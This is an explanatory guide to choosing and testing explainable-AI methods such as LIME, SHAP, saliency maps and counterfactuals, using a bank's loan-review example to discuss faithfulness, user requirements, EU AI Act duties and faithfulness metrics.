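# How to assess explainable-AI methods for a given human-AI task

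## What is being assessed when an explanation method is tested for a task?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that aims to give people an account of why an AI model produced a particular output. An explanation method is a procedure that takes a model and an input and returns such an account. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, and the account may be a list of numbers, a coloured image, a highlighted sentence or an altered version of the input. Anyone choosing a method for a working professional to use needs a way to test the candidates.

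Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications. Loan officers review the denials and can overturn them, and an analyst must choose the explanation they see beside each one. The bank hopes for appropriate reliance, which means that officers follow the model when it is right and override it when it is wrong. The analyst therefore has to determine whether a method is fit for the task, meaning that it has the properties this user, decision and setting require.

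### How the main methods work

A model works from features, the individual facts that make up an input, such as an applicant's income and debts, the words of a document, or the pixels of an image. It computes a score from these features, often a probability, that measures how strongly the input points to some outcome. A cut-off turns the score into a decision. Suppose the bank's model starts from 25 points, adds one for every £1,000 of income, subtracts two for every £1,000 of debt, and approves at 50 or more. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £10,000 scores 25 + 30 − 20 = 35, so the model denies the application.

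LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for use with any model, since it only requires submitting inputs and recording scores. It first describes the input in terms a person can recognise, such as words or image patches. It then switches off random subsets of these, records the model's score for each altered version, and fits a linear model with only a few non-zero weights, which serve as the explanation. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² over the altered versions z, where f is the original model and π(z) is larger for versions closer to the original input. Ribeiro and colleagues note that no list of patches can explain a model that classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro", and that a linear model may be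 unable to follow the original model where it is highly non-linear even close to the input.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, which uses them to divide the difference between a model's average score and its score for a particular input among the input's features. The calculation adds the features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in score. Because the order can matter, a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If a model took off 12 points only when low income and high debt occurred together, whichever feature came second would get the whole −12, and averaging over the two orders would give each −6. In a linear model with independent features, the order makes no difference,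 and each feature's share is its weight times its distance from its average. If the bank's average applicant earns £40,000 and owes £6,000, the average score is 53, and our applicant's shortfall of 18 points splits into −10 for income and −8 for debts. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive division meets three conditions: the shares add up to the score, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

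LIME and SHAP both return a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Each number depends on a baseline value, which replaces a feature when a test "removes" it. If the analyst compares our applicant with the average approved applicant, who earns, say, £42,000 and owes £3,000, the shares become −12 for income and −14 for debts, and debts move to the top of the list. Neither list is mistaken. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of assumptions. They also show that "removing" a feature can mean different things. One version of the Shapley calculation substitutes reference values regardless of the other features, while another uses only values that plausibly occur with them. The two versions are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent,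 which income and debt seldom are.

A third way to get a feature attribution is to use the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as one feature changes very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed this rate for every pixel of an image in a single backward pass through a neural network, ignored its sign, and drew the result as a picture. Such a picture is called a saliency map, which is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map over its pixels or regions. Pixel-level maps tend to be noisy, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation to the network's last convolutional layer, which consists of many small grids that each respond to some visual pattern and preserve its rough position. Their method averages the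 gradient over each grid to get its weight, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative totals to zero, so that only regions favouring the chosen class remain. The map is coarse (14 by 14 cells for the networks they describe), and software stretches it over the image. Heat maps suit a radiologist's scans better than a loan file. For the bank's toy model, the gradient is +1 for income and −2 for debt for every applicant, so it gives no information about where this applicant stands.

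A rationale is a subset of the input features marked as important, without numerical scores. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for text models, treats rationales as snippets that support an output; for the bank, these might be two sentences from an applicant's letter. A snippet can be sufficient for the prediction and still leave out other evidence that the model used. In one design, a first model extracts a snippet and a second predicts from that snippet alone. This makes the rationale faithful by construction, but the officer does not learn why the first model extracted that snippet. Other methods pick the words with the highest attention weights, which a network assigns to words as it processes them. DeYoung and colleagues caution that these weights are not in general a faithful guide, probably because the network has by then mixed each word with its context.

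A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input for which the model would have returned a different output. Our applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, or with debts of £2,500. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this format for automated decisions, ideally using the smallest change that gives the different result. Which change is smallest depends on how it is measured. Here the debt change is smaller in pounds, but the income change is smaller in percentage terms. Wachter and colleagues therefore favour giving several counterfactuals and considering what the person can actually change. They wrote with applicants in mind, who may want to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, whereas an officer reviewing the same denial has other questions.

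The bank could also do without a separate explanation method. Lundberg and Lee say that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, and the scoring rule above is such a model. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes models built to be readable from post hoc methods, which extract information from a model after training. A developer can make a model readable by restricting the number of features with non-zero weights (sparsity) or by keeping it small enough for a person to work through by hand (simulatability). The model may then be less accurate when the underlying relationship is complicated. A simple form also doesn't guarantee readability. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that nobody can take in a linear model in which hundreds of features contribute.

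A scoring rule is a global explanation because it covers all applicants, while most of the methods above give local explanations, each covering one output. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that a person who must justify a specific decision needs a local explanation, while someone looking for bias may need a global one. The kind of explanation needed may therefore depend on the usage context, which is the purpose for which a person seeks an explanation, such as debugging, auditing or deciding a case.

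### Accuracy, faithfulness and usefulness

When officers make poor decisions after seeing an explanation, the fault can lie in the model, the explanation's account of the model, or the explanation's relevance to the officers' problem. Murdoch and colleagues call success in these three areas predictive accuracy (the model captures the real relationships in the data), descriptive accuracy (the explanation captures what the model learned) and relevancy (the explanation gives a particular audience insight into its problem). Descriptive accuracy corresponds to what most of the literature calls faithfulness, or sometimes fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour.

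Suppose the bank's model has wrongly learned to treat a recent change of address as a sign of default. A faithful explanation will put the change of address near the top of the list. The officer will rightly find this odd, because the explanation has exposed a fault in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical case in which patients' identity numbers happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis in both the training and the validation data. A faithful list of important features would reveal this problem even though accuracy figures would not.

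Conversely, a model may deny the right applicants while the explanation beside each denial cites features that played no part in it. An explanation can also be entirely true of an accurate model and still be no help to the person using it. For example, a chart of the contributions of sixty features doesn't help an officer who has three minutes and wants to know whether the income figure on file is out of date. Murdoch and colleagues make the same point about genomics, where a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different, though consistent, interpretation of the same model.

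Explanation methods are also assessed for stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input, the random seed or the trained model changes slightly. LIME draws its altered inputs at random, so two runs on the same applicant can return different weights. Murdoch and colleagues regard stability as a precondition for trusting an interpretation, and they require it of the model as well as the explanation.

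### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can fail on faithfulness without anyone noticing, because a false account may be convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is true of the model. Their clearest case is a text generator trained on explanations written by people and then used to comment on a model's decisions. The generator learns to produce sentences that sound like good human reasons, but nothing in its training ties those sentences to the model's own calculation. They also describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome here, because the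 judge would base a legal decision on a false account and have no reason to doubt it.

The analyst cannot establish which explanations are accurate by asking the officers, because their approval measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who do not know how the model reached its score have nothing to check an explanation against, and that people who did know would not need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with passages that human annotators marked as relevant has the same problem, because annotators mark what a sensible reader would rely on. A model may rely on something else, particularly in the cases it gets wrong, which are the cases where an officer most needs an accurate explanation.

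Jacovi and Goldberg extend the warning to people's performance, which is less obvious. They imagine a heat map over the words of a text that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking maps, distrust the others, and make better decisions, even though every map misstated what the model had used. The case is artificial, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will have some of the same effect. The case also shows that usefulness matters in its own right. This heat map would serve officers who only had to catch the model's mistakes well, but an officer who gave an applicant the highlighted words as the reasons for a denial would be telling them something false.

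An explanation does not have to be perfectly faithful. It approximates the model and loses information by design, so there is nearly always some input for which it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to replace "faithful or not" with degrees of faithfulness, measured for a given model and task or within a given region of inputs. For the bank, a method that works well on salaried applicants and badly on the self-employed might still be usable for the first group. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that when designers call a model inherently interpretable, that claim should be tested by the same standards as post hoc methods.

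### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and what they have to do.

At the most demanding level, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded, real users carry out the real task. The bank's officers would review actual denials with each candidate explanation, and the analyst would count the errors they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a comparison with how much an explanation written by a human colleague would have helped. Such an experiment directly tests what the bank wants, but it takes up trained staff's time and needs careful design. Shortening the task reduces the effort somewhat. The result also applies only to the task tested, so a method that helps loan officers may not help radiologists.

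Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on a simplified task. Lay participants can take the officers' place, which allows larger samples at lower cost. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the model to return a different output (counterfactual simulation). Choosing between two explanations measures little besides plausibility. Forward simulation gets closer to measuring faithfulness, because participants' predictions can be checked against the model's output whatever they thought of the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg list it among the ways to test how well an explanation matches a model's decisions. The weakness of human-grounded evaluation is that participants with no lending experience and no money at stake may use an explanation quite differently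 from an officer. The designer therefore has to judge which features of the real task the simplified one must preserve.

The remaining level, functionally-grounded evaluation, involves no people. Software computes technical metrics from the model and the data, and these serve as proxies for the quality of an explanation. Examples are sparsity and the drop in the model's score after the features ranked highest in the explanation are removed. Such tests are inexpensive and repeatable, and they suit methods that are still immature or settings where an experiment on people would be unethical. Their value depends on the choice of proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or constraint in question, and they leave open which proxies suit which real applications.

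### Technical objective and use case

A proxy can only be judged for a particular purpose, and developers of explanation methods often state the purpose as broadly as "trust" or "debugging". In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) trace much of the trouble to this vagueness. A method's technical objective is the precise kind of information about the model that it is built to supply, while a use case is the practical problem that the method's users want to solve. Chen and colleagues compare explanation methods to a doctor's instruments. An x-ray can reveal a fracture and a heart monitor can reveal an irregular rhythm, but neither gives the doctor a general understanding of the patient's health. They sort technical objectives into four kinds, each with a local and a global version.

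| Technical objective | Question about the model | What the analyst must specify | Typical technical metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How does the presence or absence of a feature affect the output? | The meaning of "importance" and the baseline value | Change in the output when the important features change |
| Counterfactual | What low-cost change to the input gives the desired output? | The measure of cost | How often the change really alters the output |
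| Approximation | What simple model behaves like this one in a given region? | The region and the type of simple model | Agreement between the two models in that region |
| Sample importance | Which training examples influenced the output? | Varies from method to method | Success at finding corrupted training examples |

Chen and colleagues say that people commonly mistake one kind of explanation for another. In the bank example, the applicant's income had a Shapley value of −10 relative to the average applicant. An officer might take this to mean that an average income would have secured the loan, but it would have raised the score only from 35 to 45, which is still a denial. The attribution was correct, but the officer would need a counterfactual explanation to know whether an average income would have changed the decision. Gradients can be misread in a similar way, because a pixel that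 moves the score when slightly altered is not necessarily one whose removal would matter.

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose first narrowing the use case until success can be distinguished from failure. In their example, a developer who wants to debug an image model realises that the actual worry is whether the model detects tennis rackets by looking for tennis players. The bank's analyst might likewise narrow "help officers review denials" to "help officers spot denials that rest on an outdated income figure". The next step is to check whether a simpler tool, such as a display of the model's confidence or the date of each entry in the file, is enough.

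The analyst then tests the remaining methods in two ways. A faithfulness evaluation measures whether a method meets its technical objective, and a usefulness evaluation measures whether people succeed at the use case with its help. Chen and colleagues advise some caution about good faithfulness results. A method will normally do well on a metric close to the quantity it was built to optimise, so a comparison on that metric alone favours it over methods with other objectives. They also suggest simulation evaluation, a form of usefulness evaluation that is easier to run than a study with people. Software stands in for the user on a simulated version of the real task with a known answer. The bank could train one model that relies on outdated income figures and another that does not, and compute whether each candidate's explanations differ enough to tell the models apart. A failure would point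 to the explanations themselves, since no officer would have interpreted them. If the faithfulness scores then rise and fall with the officers' success in a real trial, the analyst has some grounds for using those scores to screen later candidates for the same use case.

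## Which properties does a particular task require?

Before testing any explanation method, the bank's analyst needs to list the properties that the loan officers' task requires. The analyst can work out most of them from five facts about the task: who the user is, what they decide, what harm a wrong explanation would cause, how much time they have, and what they can check for themselves.

### From the task to a list of requirements

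In the narrowed use case, officers look for denials that rest on an outdated income figure. They know lending but not machine learning, so the explanation should give amounts in pounds and use the headings of the application form. They decide whether a single denial stands, so they need a local explanation. They have three minutes per file, which is enough time to read a handful of entries. If the explanation wrongly lists debts first, an officer will check the debts, find them correct and let a mistaken denial stand.

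How strict the requirements need to be depends heavily on what the user can check. An officer can open the file and see that the income figure is two years old, but can't check whether the model relied on that figure, because officers have no way to change an entry and rerun the model. The analyst has to establish that beforehand. A developer at the same bank can change the figure and watch the score, so a wrong explanation may waste no more than an hour of the developer's time. An error rate that the developer would accept may be unacceptable for the officers.

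A person's job title is only a rough guide to which properties their task requires. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) draws on a framework by Suresh and colleagues that separates what people know from what they want to achieve, since people in any role may want to check a model for bias. An officer who notices a run of odd denials and begins to suspect a problem with the model has the same goal as an auditor, and now needs an explanation that covers many applicants.

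Each requirement also needs a test. For faithfulness, the analyst could require that, whenever the explanation ranks income first, replacing the applicant's income with the average applicant's changes the score more than replacing any other entry in the same way. Some criteria have no standard test. Liao and colleagues, for example, knew of no established way to measure how well an explanation communicates the model's uncertainty. They suggest asking people to judge from the explanation whether a prediction is uncertain, and comparing their answers with the model's actual uncertainty. In their view, forward simulation can't replace such a test, because someone may predict the model's output perfectly without knowing when it is likely to be wrong.

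### What experts and users say they need

Liao and colleagues collected 12 criteria from the literature and asked people how important each one would be in different situations. The table gives each criterion's average rating across contexts, from 1 ("not important") to 5 ("very important").

| Criterion | What it means for the user | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The explanation is true of how the AI reached its output | 4.31 |
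| Translucence | The user learns the explanation's limits, such as the conditions under which it holds | 4.27 |
| Uncertainty communication | The user learns how confident the AI is | 4.20 |
| Stability | Similar cases get consistent explanations | 4.05 |
| Interactivity | The user can ask follow-up questions | 3.97 |
| Comprehensibility | The explanation is easy to understand | 3.96 |
| Completeness | The explanation covers everything the AI uses, or carries over to many outputs | 3.78 |
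| Actionability | The user can work out what to do next | 3.72 |
| Personalization | The level of detail and the style suit this user | 3.54 |
| Coherence | The explanation agrees with what the user already knows about the domain | 3.46 |
| Compactness | The user gets only the necessary information | 3.22 |
| Novelty | The user learns something new or surprising | 2.93 |

Two groups supplied the ratings. For the first, Liao and colleagues contacted 25 researchers who had published substantially on explainable AI and asked them to pass the survey on. Thirty-five experts took part, 32 of them researchers and three data scientists. Each expert considered one of five applications (personal investment, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk of reoffending) and rated all the criteria for up to six usage contexts.

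The second group consisted of 32 crowd workers who owned financial assets. They rated an investment assistant in five contexts, leaving out model improvement because few had relevant experience. Since most knew little about explainable AI, they first worked through 12 exercises on the definitions and had to get at least half right. Liao and colleagues discarded five further responses from people who finished in under ten minutes.

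| Usage context | What the person is doing | Highest-rated criteria | Rated lower than elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model improvement (experts only) | Finding and fixing faults in the model | Faithfulness 4.61, stability 4.27, uncertainty 4.24 | Interactivity 3.33 |
| Capability assessment | Finding out what the system can and can't do before using it | Comprehensibility, uncertainty and translucence 4.24 each, faithfulness 4.10 | Completeness 3.45 |
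| Decision support | Deciding a case with the AI's advice | Uncertainty 4.31, translucence 4.24, faithfulness 4.22 | Stability 3.88, completeness 3.34 |
| Adapting control | Adjusting the system's settings or use of data | Translucence 4.46, uncertainty 4.34, faithfulness 4.31 | Comprehensibility 3.72 |
| Domain learning | Learning about the subject from the model | Stability 4.27, faithfulness 4.24, comprehensibility 4.19 | Uncertainty (3.83 among experts) |
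| Model auditing | Checking the model, for instance for legal compliance | Faithfulness 4.66, translucence 4.36, completeness 4.28 | Comprehensibility 3.60 |

Participants rated faithfulness highest overall, but its lead depends on the context. In auditing, it rates clearly higher than every other criterion. In capability assessment, it scores 4.10, below comprehensibility at 4.24, though the difference is not statistically significant. One participant said newcomers may benefit from explanations that omit some details. Liao and colleagues conclude that people will give up some faithfulness for ease of understanding when they are getting to know a system. The ratings support a weaker conclusion, because participants scored each criterion separately and never had to accept a less faithful explanation to get a clearer one.

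The other shifts make sense given what people are doing. Someone deciding a case wants to understand one output, so it matters less whether the explanation carries over to other cases. Someone learning about a domain wants patterns that hold generally, so stability and completeness matter more. Comprehensibility matters less for adapting control, which one expert attributed to the user having "time to stop and think for a while".

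Experts and end users did not differ significantly in how the context changed their priorities, but their overall priorities did differ. End users rated personalization 3.88 on average, while experts rated it 3.14. For decision support, experts rated interactivity highest, at 4.29, while end users rated it 3.81 and ranked it seventh. Liao and colleagues suspect that experts imagine a user asking the system questions, whereas users may prefer the system to offer a suitable explanation without being asked. The bank's analyst would benefit from asking some officers whether they want a question-and-answer feature before paying for one.

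These figures are a starting point for a requirements list but aren't enough to complete it. The survey had only about seven experts for each of its five applications, so it had little chance of detecting that lending needs different properties from hiring. Every end user rated the investment assistant. The medical scenario described a self-diagnosis service for the public, so nobody rated explanations for a clinician. The second decimal place also deserves little weight. The combined 4.46 for translucence in adapting control is probably a misprint, because it is higher than both groups' own averages (4.29 and 4.44). The main limitation, which Liao and colleagues acknowledge, is that participants gave opinions about imagined tasks, so their ratings don't show that an explanation with the favoured properties would have helped them.

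Liao and colleagues' participants placed compactness second from last, but experiments suggest that this low rating is misleading. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2018 study by Narayanan and colleagues in which larger explanations, with more repeated variables and more separate units of information, made the 100 participants slower and less satisfied. Perhaps length bothers people less when they imagine a task than when they do it. It is less clear whether length also harms decisions, since the same survey mentions an experiment in which the amount of information made no significant difference to performance. The high rating for uncertainty has some indirect support from another experiment in the survey, in which explanations did not significantly improve performance over showing only the AI's confidence scores.

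*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) adds task relevance to the criteria, meaning how well the explanation fits what the user has to do. In one case, participants judged the medical relevance of specific parts of an explanation. The review also finds six studies that measured how much users' own predictions changed after they saw an explanation. That measure is risky to use as a requirement because it also counts changes for the worse, such as a doctor abandoning a correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one.

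### When two criteria conflict

Liao and colleagues point out that some criteria pull against each other, so a list that demands all 12 may be impossible to satisfy.

The plainest conflict is between completeness and compactness. A complete attribution for a model with sixty features has sixty numbers, but an officer with three minutes will read perhaps four. The analyst can shorten the list based on what the officer has to decide. If the applicant is 15 points short of approval, the officer needs the entries that, if wrong, could plausibly account for the shortfall. An entry that could never shift the score by more than one point can be dropped, unless several such entries might be wrong together. An auditor checking whether postcode plays any part in denials can't use the shortened list, because a small contribution repeated over thousands of applicants may be what the audit is meant to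 find.

Some methods let the analyst set the balance between fidelity and compactness. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) describes a method that returns a region of the image as a sufficient explanation of the model's output, at a confidence level the user chooses. A higher level gives a stricter guarantee of fidelity but a less compact region. The trade-off also depends on how candidate regions are scored. Of the scoring methods compared, simply summing the attribution values gave the largest regions, while a scaled version reached comparatively high fidelity with fairly small ones. An analyst who finds the compact explanations too inaccurate should therefore try another method before relaxing the requirement for fidelity or compactness.

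Compactness is also different from comprehensibility. An explanation that shows similar past cases may be more intuitive than a list of feature weights but take up more space. If the officers' difficulty is understanding the numbers, shortening the list won't help them.

Coherence and faithfulness conflict whenever the model does something its users would not expect. If the bank's model penalises a recent change of address, an explanation that mentioned only income and debts would fit what the officers know about lending but hide the fault. Where the purpose is to catch such faults, a lack of coherence is useful information, and the analyst should not mark a method down for it. Coherence can still guide the presentation, since grouping features under headings that officers recognise makes an explanation easier to absorb without removing anything the model used.

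Training a model so that its explanations look right doesn't remove this conflict. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested explanation-guided learning, which adds objectives about the explanations to a model's training. In the controlled experiments, the model could exploit a shortcut, meaning a spurious feature. Two of the objectives made the explanations more plausible fairly consistently, but improved their fidelity less consistently. A third could make the model more robust when the shortcut changed while lowering the fidelity score. The paper concludes that fidelity has to be measured separately, since neither plausibility nor robustness reveals it, and that a high fidelity score alone doesn't show that the model relies on the right evidence.

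Novelty conflicts with coherence for a similar reason, and the choice between them usually depends on how the explanation will be used. A scientist looking for new hypotheses may want surprising patterns, while an officer working through a queue of files mostly doesn't. Stability can also conflict with faithfulness if the model's decisions change sharply between similar cases.

### What EU law requires

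If the bank lends in the European Union, some of the properties on its list come from the AI Act. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) names assessing loan applications among the uses the Act treats as high-risk. Two of the Act's articles deal with explanation, and they serve different people.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act protects the deployer, the organisation that uses a system. Providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions containing "concise, complete, correct and clear information" that deployers can understand. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Because the instructions must be both concise and complete, the analyst still has to decide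 what the officers need. The correctness requirement applies to the instructions, and the article sets no standard of faithfulness for the explanation beside each denial.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. A feature attribution could meet this duty only in part, because it explains the model's score but not what the officer did with it. The bank therefore needs one explanation for the officer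 before the decision and another for the applicant afterwards. US lenders have separate duties under the rules on adverse action notices.

The two articles also start at different times. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed its main high-risk requirements, citing delays to technical standards and national enforcement authorities. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product legislation in Annex I. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date is still 2 August 2026, and Article 86 follows that date. But the postponement also covers the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it is unclear whether an applicant the bank turns down before December 2027 can rely on Article 86.

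Under the amended text of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system already in use when the high-risk rules begin to apply is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

### Requirements for a developer and a clinician

Two users of the same model can need quite different explanations. For example, a hospital might use an AI model to score chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. A developer suspects that the model has learned to recognise the lettering that one ward's scanner prints in the corner of each image. A clinician in the emergency department has two minutes to decide whether to start treating a patient whose X-ray the model has flagged.

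The developer understands machine learning, has several days, and must decide whether to retrain the model. A false lead wastes an afternoon, since the developer can test it by covering the lettering on a few hundred images and rerunning the model. Missing a shortcut is much worse, because nothing would prompt anyone to look for it again. The clinician can examine the patient and look at the scan but can't test the model. A wrong explanation may lead the clinician to treat a healthy patient or dismiss a correct alert, and no later step would catch the mistake.

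The survey ratings help with many of the entries below, but in several places the details of the task outweigh them. Experts rated completeness only 3.67 for model improvement in general, but this developer needs it because an incomplete explanation may leave out the feature that matters. Compactness got 3.09 for decision support, yet a clinician with two minutes can't use a long explanation, and the experiment on explanation size also supports compactness. Liao and colleagues also cite a 2020 study of physicians by Xie and colleagues, in which decision-makers short of time were less interested in global explanations and preferred less distracting information. The analyst can also relax the criteria of uncertainty communication for this developer and interactivity for the clinician, although experts rated both highly (4.24 for model improvement and 4.29 for decision support, respectively).

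In the table, "must" means the analyst rejects any method that fails the requirement, however well it does on other properties. "Can trade" means the analyst may accept a shortfall in return for a gain on another property, using whatever weighing rule they choose.

| Property | Developer looking for a spurious feature | Clinician deciding under time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Must: covering a region that the map marks as important changes the score more than covering other regions of the same size | Must: the method passes the same test beforehand, on the kinds of scan this department sees |
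| Completeness | Must: the maps show every region with a material effect, over a large and varied set of images | Can trade: the main regions behind this one alert are enough |
| Stability | Must: reruns on the same image mark the same regions, so that the developer can tell a pattern from noise | Must for reruns on the same scan; can trade across different patients |
| Translucence | Must: the developer knows the baseline value, since painting regions black can't reveal reliance on an area that is already black | Must: a warning appears on types of scan for which the method failed its tests |
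| Uncertainty communication | Can trade: the developer can inspect the model's scores directly | Must: clinicians in a trial can tell a borderline alert from a confident one |
| Comprehensibility | Can trade: the developer has the training and the time to study a difficult output | Must: clinicians in a trial interpret the explanation correctly within the time available |
| Compactness | Can trade: several hundred maps are acceptable | Must: one or two marked regions, readable at a glance |
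| Coherence | Can trade: a medically odd region is a lead to follow up | Can trade: familiar clinical terms help, but the display may not hide regions because they look irrelevant |
| Interactivity | Can trade: the developer can write further tests | Can trade: two minutes leave little time for questions |

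## How is faithfulness measured?

Nobody has an independent record of why a neural network gave a particular output, so researchers test explanations by experiment. They change the features that an explanation marks as important, or change all the others, then run the model again and check whether the effect on its score matches the explanation. For example, the bank requires that when an explanation ranks income highest, replacing the income should change the score more than replacing any other entry.

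These tests differ in which altered inputs the tester compares with the original, how the tester judges the model's response to each, and how those judgements are combined into a single figure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) rewrites eight published metrics in these terms. In its notation, the model's score rises with the model's support for the output being explained. For a classifier, the score is usually the probability of the class predicted for the original input, even when the model would classify an altered input differently. To test explanations of denials, the bank's analyst would have to reverse the sign of the model's score, because a high score supports approval.

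### A model with three features

A small model makes the metrics easy to compare. Its score is f = 2a + b + 3bc, so the input a = b = c = 1 scores 6. Removing a feature here means setting it to a baseline value of 0. The last term adds 3 points only when b and c are both present, so removing either one loses all 3 of those points.

Shapley values assign 2 points to a, 2.5 to b and 1.5 to c, because they split the 3 shared points equally between b and c. The gradients are 2, 4 and 3, because changing b or c alone would affect the whole shared term. Both lists are correct by their own definitions, but they imply different drops in the score when features are removed. In the table, the implied drop is the sum of the removed features' attributions.

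| Features removed | Score left | Actual drop | Drop implied by Shapley values | Drop implied by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| b | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| c | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| a and b | 0 | 6 | 4.5 | 6 |
| a and c | 1 | 5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| b and c | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| all three | 0 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

### Comparing attributions with score changes

LIME's fitting objective also measures faithfulness. It is the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² over the altered inputs z, where π(z) is the weight of each input, f is the original model and g is the simple model. Lower is better, and 0 means that g reproduces f's score on every altered input with nonzero weight. In the example, an attribution becomes a simple model that starts from 6 and subtracts the drop the attribution implies. If all seven removals count equally, the squared errors add up to 9 for the Shapley values and 18 for the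 gradients. If each removed feature divides an input's weight by four, the totals are 1.4 for the Shapley values and 0.7 for the gradients, so the gradients do better. Before comparing totals, the analyst therefore has to decide how far from the original input an explanation should hold.

The same approach works for any explanation that can produce a prediction, such as a small decision tree fitted to the model's outputs. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that the tester is then comparing two functions and can use any ordinary measure of fit. For example, an analyst who worries mainly about the tree predicting approval where the model predicts denial could count only those errors.

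Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, is the average of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² over random draws of I, a list of amounts to subtract from the features. Here f is the model, x is the input, and φ is the list of attributions. The product φ·I multiplies each attribution by the amount subtracted from its feature and adds up the results, which gives the drop in output that the attributions imply. The term in square brackets is the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better, and 0 means that every implied drop equals the actual drop.

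Faithfulness correlation (Bhatt et al., 2020) is the correlation between the same two quantities across random groups of n features. For each group, the tester adds up the attributions, replaces the features with baseline values, and records the drop in the score. Higher is better, up to a maximum of 1. The next table applies both metrics to the example, by number of features removed at once.

| Features removed at once | Infidelity, Shapley values | Infidelity, gradients | Correlation, Shapley values | Correlation, gradients |
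|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Three | 0 | 9 | Undefined | Undefined |

The gradients exactly predict the effect of removing any one feature, but they count the shared 3 points twice when b and c are removed together. The Shapley values understate the effect of removing b or c alone but give the correct total. When two features are removed at a time instead of one, the gradients' correlation changes from perfect to negative, even though the model and explanation are the same. When all three are removed, there is only one possible group, so the correlation can't be calculated.

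Correlation also ignores scale. If every number in an explanation were ten times too large, its correlation would be unaffected, but its infidelity would be very high. This error matters little to an officer who reads only the order of the entries, but it would badly mislead one who reads the amounts.

Infidelity can also be miscalculated when the features have different units. A gradient is a rate per unit, whereas a Shapley value covers the whole distance from the baseline. In the example, every feature moves by 1, so the two are comparable. In the bank's case, the applicant's income was £10,000 from the average and had a Shapley value of −10. The analyst would have to divide that value by the gap before using it in the infidelity formula, or the implied change would be ten times too large.

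Sarpong and Commey explain that, for any fixed way of drawing I, one attribution has the lowest infidelity, and a least-squares fit to the model's responses finds it. If the tester draws the seven removals equally often, that attribution is (2.375, 2.875, 1.875). Its infidelity is 0.80, compared with 1.29 for the Shapley values and 2.57 for the gradients. LIME is similar to this procedure, and Subhash and colleagues describe its explanations as optimal for infidelity. This is exactly true only if LIME uses the same altered inputs and weights, can use every feature, and must match the model's score on the original input.

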